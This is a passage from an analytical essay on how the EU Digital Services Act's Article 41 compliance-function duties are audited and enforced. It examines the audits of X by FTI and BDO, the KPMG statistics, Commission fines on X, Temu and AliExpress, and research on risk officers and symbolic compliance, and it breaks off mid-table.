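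The investigation may not reveal what X's compliance officers did. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists the provisions at issue as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2), but not Article 41. The duty to send risk reports to the Commission is in Article 42(4), not 42(2). The Commission can therefore decide whether X should have assessed Grok without establishing whether a compliance officer objected to the launch or knew about it in time.

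## Auditing the compliance function

An independent auditor must examine the work of a very large service's compliance officers each year, whereas the Commission may be able to decide the Grok case without finding out what X's compliance officers did. The audit covers all seven paragraphs of Article 41, so the auditor must judge whether the compliance function has enough authority and whether the board takes an active part in decisions on risk. In practice, auditors have mostly done the easier task of checking whether the provider has documents that give the function its powers and the board its duties.

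### What the auditor has to do

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets the rules for these audits. Before the audit starts, the provider must give the auditor a description of its internal controls for each duty, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and information on how it makes decisions, including the role of the compliance function. Internal controls are any processes or checks that the provider uses to monitor and ensure compliance, including measures by compliance officers and the management body. The auditor therefore has to examine the compliance function twice, as a duty in its own right and as a control that supports the other duties. The provider must also give the auditor access to its data, systems, premises and staff without undue delay.

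The auditor uses the provider's benchmarks to define the audit criteria, the standards for judging compliance. Fernway's charter gives product teams five working days to answer a compliance officer's question. An auditor could adopt that deadline as one criterion for "sufficient authority" and check how often the teams meet it. The auditor could also comment that five days is too long for a company that releases about ten changes a day.

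Next, the auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, taking any earlier audits into account. A higher risk calls for more evidence. For every duty, the auditor must at least test and analyse the internal controls and analyse whether the provider complied. An auditor with reasonable doubts must also test compliance directly, through measurements, experiments or other checks. The auditor chooses any sample without interference from the provider and justifies its size in the report.

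The European Commission prescribes detailed methods for auditing risk assessment and mitigation under Articles 34 and 35, but none for Article 41. Under the methods for both Articles 34 and 35, however, the auditor must evaluate how the compliance officers performed their tasks, including ensuring that the provider identifies and mitigates its risks, and how the management body took part in the decisions. An auditor who finds a poor risk assessment therefore has to establish what the officers did about it, and a document assigning them the task isn't enough to show this.

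For each duty, the auditor then reaches one of three conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the rules define as a high but not absolute level of confidence:

- *Positive* means that the provider complied.
- *Positive with comments* also means that the provider complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that would not change the conclusion.
- *Negative* means that the provider did not comply.

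An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance either way gives no conclusion and explains why. If the provider broke a duty for only part of the year, the audit report must record that. A negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion gives almost no information about compliance with Article 41.

A provider that rejects a recommendation must also describe any alternative measures in its implementation report. The provider has one month to produce the report, which is long enough to adopt a charter or start keeping proper minutes, but not to recruit a head of compliance. When a fix will take longer than a month, the report should include dates that the next auditor can check.

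The next audit period also starts as soon as the previous one ends, before the provider has read the auditor's report. X's first period ended on 23 August 2024 and its second began the next day. If an auditor reports a weakness in late August and the provider fixes it in November, the weakness will still have been present for part of the next audit period.

### The compliance function helps to run its own audit

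Compliance officers organise the provider's side of the audit by collecting the documents, arranging the interviews and answering the auditor's questions. The European Commission also expects their monitoring to produce internal controls, so they may have helped write the benchmarks the auditor uses. Their involvement is sensible for most of the audit, because few others in the company have an overview of the whole DSA. But the audit also covers the officers' own independence, competence and authority.

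The arrangement can mislead an auditor. Officers who have done little all year can still present a well-organised file. A head of compliance whose warnings executives ignore may be reluctant to tell the auditor, especially with a colleague from the legal department in the room. But a head who wants a bigger budget may welcome a critical finding about resources.

X's *Independent Audit*, FTI Consulting's report on the service's first year under the DSA, shows how this can affect the evidence. X's contact for the audit was its global head of compliance. In explaining its conclusions on paragraphs 1 and 2 of Article 41, FTI cited the function's "readiness and open approach" in providing information. That is weak evidence of authority, because compliance officers can be very helpful to an auditor even if the company's engineers ignore them.

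The provider and the auditor can fix part of this in their written agreement, which the rules require and which must name contact points. For Article 41, the contact should be a non-executive director or the company secretary. The auditor should interview the compliance officers alone and send the findings on Article 41 directly to the board. The board should also choose the auditor, so that the head of compliance doesn't pick the firm that will judge the compliance function.

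The auditor must also examine the audit duty itself, Article 37, by reviewing the previous year's audit and judging whether the provider is cooperating with the current one. An auditor that also did the previous year's audit has to explain how it stayed objective about its own work. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that only Amazon, AliExpress, TikTok and Zalando had Article 37 in scope in the first round. There was no earlier audit to review, but the auditors could still have judged cooperation.

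FTI complained that X's claims of commercial and legal privilege had reduced the evidence it could collect in some areas. But FTI's list of audited duties omits Article 37, so it reached no conclusion on whether X had cooperated as that article requires.

### Results of the first two rounds

In the first round, covering 19 services, auditors made more remarks on paragraph 2, which concerns the head of compliance, than on any other part of Article 41. One conclusion was negative, and KPMG reports that 16% were positive with comments, which means three reports, including X's. Auditors criticised the lack of formally established management bodies, a lack of active involvement in the audit, and a failure to put formal risk management procedures in place.

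The second round's figures look better. The share of positive conclusions was 96% for paragraphs 1 and 4, 92% for paragraphs 2, 3, 5 and 6, and 88% for paragraph 7. These percentages do not match the 23 reports that KPMG counted, since 21 out of 23 is 91% and 20 out of 23 is 87%. They would fit 25 reports, the number of services with an audit duty that year. The most likely explanation is that one report in 23, or 4.3%, was rounded to 4% and then subtracted from 100 for each report without a positive conclusion. If so, 22 reports were positive on paragraphs 1 and 4, 21 on paragraphs 2, 3, 5 and 6, and 20 on paragraph 7.

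The two missing services, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025, but they were not necessarily late. Temu's duties and its first audit period both began around the start of October 2024. The auditor had a year from then to finish the report, and Temu had three more months to publish it. XNXX's dates fall about six weeks later.

According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the second round came out in late November and early December 2025. On that timetable, the third would come out around the same time in 2026. KPMG's comparison covers only the first two rounds, so its figures do not show whether the improvement has lasted.

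One platform received all the second round's negative conclusions on Article 41, but KPMG does not name it. It was not X, Snapchat or Stripchat, which received no negative conclusions at all. Nor was it one of Google's five services, because a negative conclusion requires recommendations and Google's implementation report contains none on Article 41.

Wikipedia is plausibly the platform with several negative conclusions on Article 41. It had the highest overall share of negative conclusions in the second round, after having none in the first. Its auditor gave one conclusion per article, which KPMG applied to every paragraph of that article, so a single negative conclusion on Article 41 would count as seven. KPMG's figures are consistent with this, since no paragraph was positive in every report. But this is a guess, because another platform could have failed several paragraphs separately.

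KPMG gives a little more detail, attributing the negative conclusions to gaps in documentation and governance. It notes that one platform, presumably the same one, had no clear compliance structure, which undermined its internal controls. Elsewhere, auditors mentioned a lack of structured training on the DSA and little internal communication about it. These shortcomings bear directly on the officers' task of informing and advising employees.

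Auditors also often found no governance controls they could rely on, so they had to switch to substantive testing, which means examining individual decisions or records. Normally an auditor can check that a control works, such as a rule that no feature ships without a compliance record, and then trust it to some extent. According to KPMG, 79.5% of the procedures in the first round were already wholly or partly substantive. That was understandable, since the platforms had had little time to build controls.

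The high marks for Article 41 are harder to explain given the lower marks for Articles 34 and 35. In the second round, 92% of conclusions were positive on Article 41(3), which lists compliance officers' tasks, including ensuring sound risk assessment and mitigation. Only 32% were positive on the main duty to assess risks and 30% on the duty to mitigate them, according to KPMG. Most of the other conclusions on those two duties were positive with comments, and auditors gave no conclusion on several platforms because of Commission investigations, so the gap does not mean that most platforms broke the law. Still, auditors seem to have been much more confident that compliance officers were performing their tasks than that platforms were adequately assessing and mitigating risks.

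There are two reasons to be cautious about these comparisons. KPMG audits some of the platforms, including TikTok, so it has an interest in how the audits look, and auditors apply different standards. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms handled the rule on labelling commercial content. All eight platforms passed, but their auditors interpreted the rule differently and some tested compliance more rigorously than others. Auditors may well differ in similar ways on Article 41, whose terms are vaguer.

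### X's first audit

FTI audited X between March and August 2024. Its 350-page report is the longest of the first round and one of the most critical. X's compliance officer at the time, who reported to the chief executive, had also started in March.

The table sets FTI's conclusions beside those of BDO, which audited X the following year.

| Paragraph of Article 41 | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
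| 1: independence, authority, resources | Positive, though FTI was unsure that the function had enough authority | Positive, after asking staff, including the function's own members, and inspecting documents |
| 2: head of compliance | Positive with comments, because FTI knew little about the start of the year | Positive, citing the board's assessment of the head's suitability |
| 3: officers' tasks | Positive, because X had assigned the tasks | Positive, for the same reason |
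| 4: details sent to regulators | Positive | Positive |
| 5: governance arrangements | Positive, calling the function "suitably empowered" | Positive, citing a document that sets out the board's responsibility |
| 6: yearly approval of risk strategies | Positive, because X had sent documents to the Commission, though late | Positive, citing evidence that the board had reviewed and approved the strategies |
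| 7: board's time, involvement, resources | Positive with comments, with too little evidence of involvement and none on resources | Positive, citing evidence of the board's involvement and a list of staff |

Several of FTI's conclusions do not follow from its evidence. On paragraph 1, it suggested that business teams had been slow to answer compliance requests because they were still adapting to a new law. That may be true, but paragraph 1 requires the compliance function to have "sufficient authority", and an auditor who is unsure whether it does has not reached reasonable assurance. Yet on paragraph 5, FTI called the same function suitably empowered.

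FTI seems to have tested the wrong duty when it audited compliance with paragraph 6. It treated X's transmission of documents to the Commission as evidence that the management body had approved the risk strategies, but X could have sent those documents without any director reading them.

FTI's clearest mistake was its conclusion on paragraph 7. It asked for records of how management had approved and reviewed the risk assessment, and X supplied them with management's part redacted. FTI accepted that the management body received updates on risk, but wrote that reasonable assurance "cannot be reached" on the body's involvement. It still concluded "positive with comments" because it had seen no evidence of a breach. The rules allow that conclusion only when the auditor has reached reasonable assurance that the provider complied, so FTI should have given no conclusion on paragraph 7.

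This may be partly because X's auditor, FTI, worked to a lower standard. FTI describes reasonable assurance as a level of comfort that falls short of a guarantee but is adequate "given the likely benefits achieved", while the rules require a high level of confidence.

FTI reached a positive conclusion on the officers' tasks because X had assigned every task to the compliance officer and the function. But in the same report, as Albert describes, FTI failed X on Article 34(2), which lists the factors for a risk assessment to consider, and on Article 35(1), the duty to mitigate risks. X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data risks but did not produce it.

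These conclusions can be consistent. On the narrower reading of "ensuring", officers who escalate a problem have done their job even if the management body then does nothing. But FTI would have needed evidence that X's officers had escalated the gaps, and it gave none in its reasoning on paragraph 3. FTI also found that X did not measure how effective its controls were. Officers who have to ensure *effective* measures would have needed such measurements, so FTI had an obvious reason to check whether they had asked for them.

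In fairness to the officer appointed in March 2024, X had completed its first risk assessment months earlier. But the audit covered the whole function for the whole year, including whoever held the post before. FTI could have recorded a breach for part of the year if it had established that nobody was doing the job properly in the autumn of 2023. Instead, it noted its "limited visibility" of that period and made no recommendation on paragraph 2, although a conclusion with comments should include one.

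The audit's only recommendation on Article 41 was that X should keep full minutes of all meetings held to review risk assessments. The minutes would help the next auditor see whether management was involved, but they would not address the business teams' slowness to answer.

### The change of auditor and the second audit

X declined to implement FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35. According to Albert, X cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the duties require, and the risk that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. It then replaced FTI with BDO. Of the 19 services with two rounds of published audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

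Albert suspects that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. BDO withheld judgement on all ten provisions the Commission was investigating, including Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1). As a result, the two negative conclusions disappeared without any auditor finding that X had fixed the problems.

X could offer a better defence than Albert allows. The DSA does not require a provider to keep its auditor, and some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically, as Albert acknowledges. FTI's report also had the flaws described above. KPMG notes that 17 of the 19 first-round reports followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for this kind of work, and that X's did not. BDO's report did follow it. A company could reasonably want an auditor that used the common standard, but this defence would be more convincing if X had also acted on FTI's findings.

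BDO's audit covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. X published it with an overall opinion of "negative", though BDO had not reached a negative conclusion on any duty. BDO explained that it could not test the ten provisions under investigation, and that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" if those provisions were excluded. The rules reserve a negative opinion for cases with at least one negative conclusion, so BDO should have given no overall opinion and explained why. A reader who looked only at the overall opinions would think nothing had changed at X between the two years.

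All seven of BDO's conclusions on X's compliance with Article 41 were positive. BDO lists 19 procedures for them: seven inquiries and twelve inspections of documents. It assessed whether the compliance function had sufficient authority, stature and resources by asking people at X, including members of the function. None of the procedures involved tracing a particular warning from the officer who gave it to the resulting decision.

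X had probably made real progress. The function now reported to the board of directors, and BDO found evidence that the board had approved the risk strategies, a point FTI had not properly examined. The positive conclusions could all be correct, but the same 19 procedures would give the same results at a company where the board approves everything and the engineers ignore the compliance officers.

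The rules require the auditor to take earlier audits into account when assessing risk. The most revealing thing FTI noticed in its earlier audit was that business teams were slow to respond to the compliance function. BDO could have checked whether they had become faster, but its published procedures on Article 41 include no such check.

The rules tell auditors to evaluate how compliance officers performed their tasks as part of the audits of Articles 34 and 35. Because BDO withheld judgement on those articles, it also left out this evaluation, which might have shown whether X's officers had any effect on the risk assessment. That left the audit of Article 41(3), in which BDO confirmed that the officers were responsible for the tasks.

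### The critics and the auditors' reply

Holznagel argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that auditors skipped duties the Commission was investigating, failed to define meaningful audit criteria, did little testing, looked at the procedures for assessing systemic risk more than at the results, and mostly avoided judging recommender systems. Holznagel considers FTI's audit of X more ambitious than the others. This is true for Articles 34 and 35 but less so for Article 41.

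The criticism about criteria applies most directly to the compliance function, because an auditor cannot test for "sufficient authority" without first deciding what would count as too little. When EY audited Facebook, it used the DSA's wording as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. Its contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation. BDO likewise used the wording of Article 41 as its criteria when it audited X.

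Holznagel argues that auditors who adopt the provider's definitions end up checking compliance with the provider's reading of the law. For example, a silent board could satisfy Google's definition of an actively involved board. The rules support adopting the provider's definitions more than Holznagel suggests, because the European Commission expects auditors to base their criteria on the provider's benchmarks. But its recitals also describe an auditor who finds a provider compliant by those benchmarks and still has remarks on them, which is why the conclusion "positive with comments" exists. EY could have used that conclusion to criticise Google's definition, but gave a plain "positive".

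Albert goes further, arguing that audits that reduce a difficult social problem to documents and internal controls may entrench procedure at the expense of substance, even when the auditor is tough. FTI's advice to X to keep fuller minutes is an example. Albert also asks whether platforms have already captured the audits, since they can replace an inconvenient auditor.

The auditors have replied mainly about investigations, through the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. In Albert's summary of its position paper, the group argues that auditors should often decline to conclude on a duty under investigation, because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen that could change the conclusion. KPMG presents such disclaimers as a consequence of auditors' assurance standards. Albert sees an unstated motive, the fear of liability if the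 Commission later contradicts the auditor.

That fear has some basis. FTI judged that X's advertising archive met the DSA's requirements, but the Commission later fined X partly over that archive. The rules also expressly allow an auditor to give no conclusion, which weakens Holznagel's argument that the gaps have no legal basis.

On balance, though, the critics are right. An auditor may decline to reach a conclusion when it lacks evidence, but an open investigation does not stop it from collecting evidence. The provider must give it access to data, systems and staff whether or not the Commission is investigating. The Commission might always hold information the auditor hasn't seen, even about duties it has not yet started investigating, so the group's argument would justify declining to conclude on almost every duty. Holznagel adds that an investigation is a reason for doubt, and the rules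 call for more testing when there is reasonable doubt. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice by late 2025.

The group's argument does not apply to Article 41 at X, because that article was not under investigation. A better excuse for thin testing of Article 41 is that auditors had no settled method and few earlier cases to learn from. That was a fair excuse in 2024, but it gets weaker with each round of audits.

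### Tests that would show more than documents

The audit rules already permit much stronger tests. Auditors can find out whether anyone listens to the compliance function by obtaining internal records and interviewing compliance officers, engineers, data scientists and internal auditors.

The most useful test is to trace objections to their outcome. The auditor asks for every hold, written objection and warning to the board from the year. For some or all of these, the auditor collects the officer's original message, the product team's reply, the decision and the name of whoever made it. The auditor then checks the release system to see what the company shipped and when, and later figures to see whether the risk changed.

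Fernway's board approved its messaging feature in March on condition that strangers could not message anyone under 16. The minutes are in order and would satisfy an auditor who read nothing else. But an auditor who also checked the release log might find that the feature went live in the EU three days before the board met, or that engineers let strangers message under-16s again in May because usage had fallen. Either entry would be stronger evidence about how the compliance function works than its entire charter.

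A log of objections includes only those that someone made, so the auditor also has to start from the company's releases and check whether the officers should have seen them. Fernway makes 3,600 changes a year, including 3,400 that the officers mostly never see. If 5% of those 3,400 should have gone to the officers and the auditor picks 60 at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% should have gone to them, the chance falls to about 45%, so the auditor should add changes chosen for their risk, such as any that affect minors. The auditor can also start from a known harm, such as a surge in complaints, and find out when the officers first heard of the feature behind it.

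Response times are easy to measure and would have settled FTI's doubt about X, but an average is not enough. If Fernway's officers sent 400 questions in a year and got 360 answers within the five-day deadline, the 90% success rate would look good. It would look much worse if all 40 late answers concerned features that launched before the reply came. The auditor should sort the late answers by team and by the seriousness of the launch.

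Interviews are more informative if the auditor, rather than the compliance function, chooses who takes part. The auditor could ask several product managers, separately, to describe the last time a compliance officer changed something they were building. If none can think of an example, the officers should be able to produce a documented one. Officers who left during the year may be the best witnesses, if the company releases them from any confidentiality agreement.

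To test independence, the auditor should read the personnel files of officers who objected to a launch and look for a cut bonus, a poor appraisal or a sudden transfer. A compliance team of four or five is too small for statistical analysis, so the auditor has to judge each case individually. To test the board's involvement, the auditor can compare the strategy the executives proposed with the one the board adopted, and check that the directors received the head of compliance's comments unedited.

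These tests take longer than inspecting a charter, and the provider pays for the time. Officers who know that an auditor will count their objections may raise trivial ones to look busy, or executives may press them to settle disputes by telephone. The auditor should therefore not set a target for the number of objections or treat a low number as a failure in itself. A low number may mean that product teams consulted the officers early, which the interviews and the sample of releases would help to show.

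The auditor needs the complete records, even if a provider objects that they are privileged or commercially sensitive. The DSA lets the provider remove confidential information from the published report. If a provider refuses to share the records, the auditor should record that it could not reach a conclusion, and give a separate conclusion on whether the provider cooperated.

The results should also affect the conclusion on Article 41. If Fernway's teams had released three of ten features while an officer's hold was in force, the function would have lacked sufficient authority. The auditor should then reach a negative conclusion on paragraph 1, however good the charter was.

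## Judging whether the function changes what a company does

If product teams release features while a compliance officer's hold is in force, the compliance function has plainly failed. Success is harder to see, because the officers' best work may be stopping a feature from launching. The ideal test would compare a platform's behavior under a strong compliance function with how the same platform would have behaved without one. No such comparison seems to exist for the DSA. The available evidence includes the Commission's enforcement record and studies of banks and of compliance offices in other fields.

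### How the Commission enforces the DSA

A case often begins with a request for information, which the Commission can send before it opens proceedings. Article 67, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission question the provider's auditors as well as the provider. The provider may decline to answer a simple request but must answer one made by formal decision. The Commission can also interview people, inspect premises and order a company to keep documents.

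When the Commission opens formal proceedings, it suspects a breach but has not yet found one. If its investigation supports the suspicion, it sends the provider preliminary findings, and the provider can examine the file and reply. The DSA sets no deadline for any of this. After opening proceedings, the Commission took 19 months to fine Temu, nearly two years to fine X and 28 months to fine AliExpress.

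The provider can avoid a finding on some or all of the suspected breaches by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. TikTok did this over its archive of advertisements in December 2025, promising to show each advertisement in full and update the archive within 24 hours. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok has up to 12 months to carry out its promises. Because the Commission closes such a case without deciding whether the provider broke the law, the outcome reveals little about the compliance function.

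Otherwise the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision, which orders the provider to end the breach and may fine it. If the breach concerns Section 5, which includes Article 41, Article 75 adds "enhanced supervision", which requires an action plan and an extra audit. The Commission accepted X's action plan in July 2026 and Temu's in October.

Temu's plan has five measures, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform, test its safeguards with reliable metrics, and examine the limits of its content moderation, the effect of its recommender systems and the ways sellers manipulate its features. It has four months to produce an interim assessment. None of the measures mentions the compliance function, though competent officers would have insisted on all five in the first yearly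 assessment.

### The record to December 2026

KPMG counted the Commission's actions in January 2026. The European Commission's own list, updated on 6 November, gives higher totals.

| Action | KPMG, January 2026 | Commission's list, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | 58 | 76 |
| Investigations opened | 15 | 18 |
| Fines | 1 | 3 |

The November totals count Facebook and Instagram separately. Counting them once gives 68 requests and 16 investigations. The three new investigations concern Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com.

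The apparent rise in requests is misleading. The latest request on the list dates from 26 November 2025, before KPMG published its figure, so KPMG must have counted differently. Jóźwiak (2025), in *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, had already counted more than 70. The list also omits three requests to X that the European Commission mentions in *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X.

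Some announcements don't appear on the November list. The Commission has accepted commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. It has also issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements and, in a further step, against Temu over measures to reduce the risk of illegal products. The Commission has issued three fines so far, totalling €870 million.

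### The fine on X and the later decisions

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, its first fine under the DSA. X sold blue checkmarks to subscribers but kept the design Twitter had used to mark accounts it had verified. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that X's human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application.

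The other two breaches concerned transparency. X's advertising archive made users wait three minutes and 20 seconds for every report, even an empty one. It contained only 58% of the advertisements X had shown to a sample of French users. X also did not approve any researcher's application for access to public data before 26 January 2024, and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May 2024.

A compliance officer could have discovered the archive's delay by timing it. The breaches lasted at least 27 months, starting on the day X's duties began, so either X's officers did not test the archive or nobody acted on what they found. The Commission did not address the compliance function when it set the fine. It found no aggravating circumstances and one mitigating circumstance, the newness of the law. It did cite the companies' experience in compliance, but as a reason X could not have been unaware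 of the breaches.

A provider therefore can't count on a lower fine because it has a compliance function. The Commission borrows its method for setting fines from competition law, where it has long refused to reduce fines for compliance programmes. A written warning that the board ignored could help the Commission prove intent. That risk gives executives a reason to act on warnings but also to discourage officers from writing them down.

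The decision also complicates the choice of management body. The Commission addressed it to X's Irish company, two parent companies and Elon Musk, and treated them together as "the provider of X". It did so to decide who was liable and did not rule on Article 41. But if the provider can include the parent, the Irish board may not be the only body with duties under that article. Corporate groups now have a stronger reason to add a reporting line to the parent's board.

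The later fines concerned risk more directly. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment, which it called "a particularly serious infringement". Among other gaps, Temu had not assessed whether its affiliate programme, which pays creators a commission on sales, could expose more people to unsafe products (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA fine so far, over counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

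The law firm Slaughter and May objects that the risk duties depend on self-incrimination, since platforms must explain why their services are dangerous and then wait for the Commission to judge their response. The objection has some force, because the Commission used AliExpress's own risk assessments as evidence against the company. But the Commission also fined Temu for assessing too little, so saying less is no safer. Compliance officers can fairly tell a nervous board that the best protection is a candid assessment followed by measures that work.

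### Why no case rests on Article 41

The Commission has announced no proceeding or decision based on Article 41. The X decision concerns Articles 25, 39 and 40(12), the Temu decision concerns Article 34, and the AliExpress decision concerns Articles 34 and 35.

The Commission looked at the compliance function once, on 12 October 2023, when it asked X about ten provisions, including Article 41. X's duties had begun about six weeks earlier. X replied in October and November. When the Commission opened proceedings in December, it left out Article 41 and four of the other provisions. X's answers on the compliance function are not public. The Commission may have found them satisfactory, although X's compliance officer was still reporting to the chief executive in 2024.

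The Commission may have asked other providers similar questions, but Fabbri points out that the Commission generally presumes it should not disclose its requests or other evidence. Even the X decision was first made public by a committee of the US House of Representatives, in January 2026. The Commission published it months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

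One obstacle to an Article 41 case is that a breach is hard to prove. The Commission could test X's archive by running searches, and Fabbri observes that outsiders could in principle reproduce most of the Commission's findings. But to show that compliance officers lack "sufficient authority", the Commission would need internal messages and candid witnesses. In most cases it would also have to contradict an auditor, though it has told X that it need not accept an audit's outcome at face value.

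The Commission would also gain little by adding Article 41 to a case about a bad risk assessment. The maximum fine and the enhanced supervision would be the same, and the provider's lawyers would have another vague term to contest. Politics may also have played a part. Jóźwiak describes a cautious strategy that began with the easier cases, at a time of trade tension with the United States. That strategy explains less now that the Commission has issued preliminary findings on users' well-being against both TikTok and Meta.

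The lack of any gain is probably the main reason, and it is a sensible one when the harm is already visible. It does not apply when a platform's compliance function is badly understaffed but nothing has gone wrong yet, because Article 41 may then be the Commission's only ground for acting. Such a case would do more to prevent harm than another charge against a company already facing a fine.

### What a breach can show

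Auditors have given mostly positive conclusions on Article 41 to platforms that the Commission suspects of seriously breaching other provisions. The evidence doesn't show that the compliance function is useless.

Nobody observes the breaches that compliance officers prevent. Suppose teams at Fernway propose 20 launches in a year that would break the law. The officers stop 16, so there are four breaches instead of 20, and the Commission investigates one of them. The public sees a favourable audit and an open investigation, and may reasonably wonder whether the officers make any difference.

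The platforms under investigation are not a random sample either. The Commission has opened proceedings on 13 of the 29 services it has ever designated. The 13 are social networks, marketplaces, adult sites and a travel site, where the risks are high or complaints are common. If riskier companies also hire more compliance officers, a simple comparison would show more breaches at companies with more officers, even if every officer prevents some.

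A good record calls for the same caution. Google's five services have faced no DSA proceedings, and EY reached positive conclusions on Google's compliance function. The function may work well, but it may also be that Google Maps creates fewer of the risks that concern the Commission, and regulators choose which cases to bring.

Too few services are close to the user threshold to compare those just above it with those just below. The extra duties for services above the threshold also start together, so any improvement could come from the audit, the risk assessment or fear of the Commission rather than from Article 41.

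### Evidence from banks

Banks provide better data, because many more of them have had risk officers, for much longer, and their losses are measurable. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 large listed US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management from these facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was an executive officer;
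- whether the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met.

They measured tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses, by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. This held when they compared each bank with itself over time, so permanent differences between cautious and reckless banks can't explain the result.

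The index mostly measures what Article 41 calls "stature". *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the reporting line instead. It compared US banks' share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) during the 2007–2008 crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had either no significant link with performance or a negative one.

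This is the closest evidence there is for Article 41's direct reporting line, but it does not prove that the line caused the better results. A careful board may both listen to its risk officer and avoid bad mortgages. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes only the differences that stay constant. If a cautious new chief executive promotes the risk officer and cuts risky lending in the same year, the effect of the cut could look like an effect of the promotion. Both studies also depend heavily on one crisis.

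Later research is less encouraging. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) examined these committees before and after a US law made them compulsory for larger banks, and found that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average. It argues that a committee can still be valuable, because its job is to keep risk at the level the board wants, which isn't necessarily low. A platform's board could likewise use a good compliance function to take as much risk as it thinks the Commission will tolerate.

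In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied more than 150 large US banks and found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives. They suggest that the officers tried to maximise returns within the rules, and that other managers grew less careful because someone else was watching. This is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's results, since a bank can appoint an officer without giving that officer high rank. The finding is still a warning for platforms, where a product manager may stop worrying about children's safety once the compliance team has a procedure for it.

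Banks lose money on bad loans, while platforms may profit from a harmful feature, and no statistical method can remove that difference in incentives. The bank studies are a fair reason to give the head of compliance high rank and access to the board, but they don't show how much harm to users this will prevent.

### Paper compliance and officers with influence

*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman, 1992) offers a sociological explanation for compliance offices, based on how US employers responded to civil rights law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they created equal opportunity offices and written policies to show they were paying attention to it. Some of these offices and policies changed how employers treated people, but an employer could have them without treating people any differently.

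*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined about 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination and found that judges had increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked. An auditor who passes a platform because it has assigned the right tasks to its compliance officers makes the same mistake.

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that companies adopt compliance programmes partly to reduce their liability, and that there is little evidence that the programmes deter misconduct. US sentencing rules lower the penalty for a company that has such a programme. The Commission gave X no such reduction, so a purely cosmetic function is less useful to a company under the DSA, although it may still satisfy an auditor.

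Bamberger and Mulligan (2015) are more hopeful in *Privacy on the Ground*, which draws on interviews with corporate privacy officers and others in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. In the US and Germany, leading privacy officers had high rank, access to senior management and colleagues in business units. They helped shape products and treated privacy as a matter of protecting people. In the other three countries, privacy staff more often had the narrower job of meeting formal requirements. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the officers' influence in the US and Germany to broad legal standards and active regulators, which gave companies a reason to listen to them.

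Their evidence comes largely from respected privacy officers describing their own work, who may have overestimated their influence. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and others who design products, and found that privacy barely figured in much of their work. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he applies Edelman's argument to the privacy profession and describes how assessments and checklists can replace real protection.

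Both accounts could be true of the same company, because a privacy officer can persuade the board to adopt a strict policy that the engineers never hear about. Article 41 guarantees access to the board but doesn't require providers to place officers among engineers, where Waldman found the weakness. A provider that wants the results Bamberger and Mulligan describe has to place officers there on its own initiative.

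The researchers disagree more deeply about vague law. Edelman thinks vagueness lets companies define compliance in ways that suit them. Bamberger and Mulligan think it lets a capable officer demand more than the minimum, because nobody is sure what the minimum is. The second effect depends on people fearing the regulator. The fines on Temu and AliExpress have probably made officers' warnings about the DSA's risk duties more persuasive. There has been no case under Article 41 itself, so Edelman's account is the safer guide to what companies will do about it.

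### Signs of a working function

Without reading a company's internal records, outsiders can look for several signs of whether the compliance function changes what the company does. Each sign has another possible explanation, so one alone proves little.

| Sign | Who can check it | What else could explain it |
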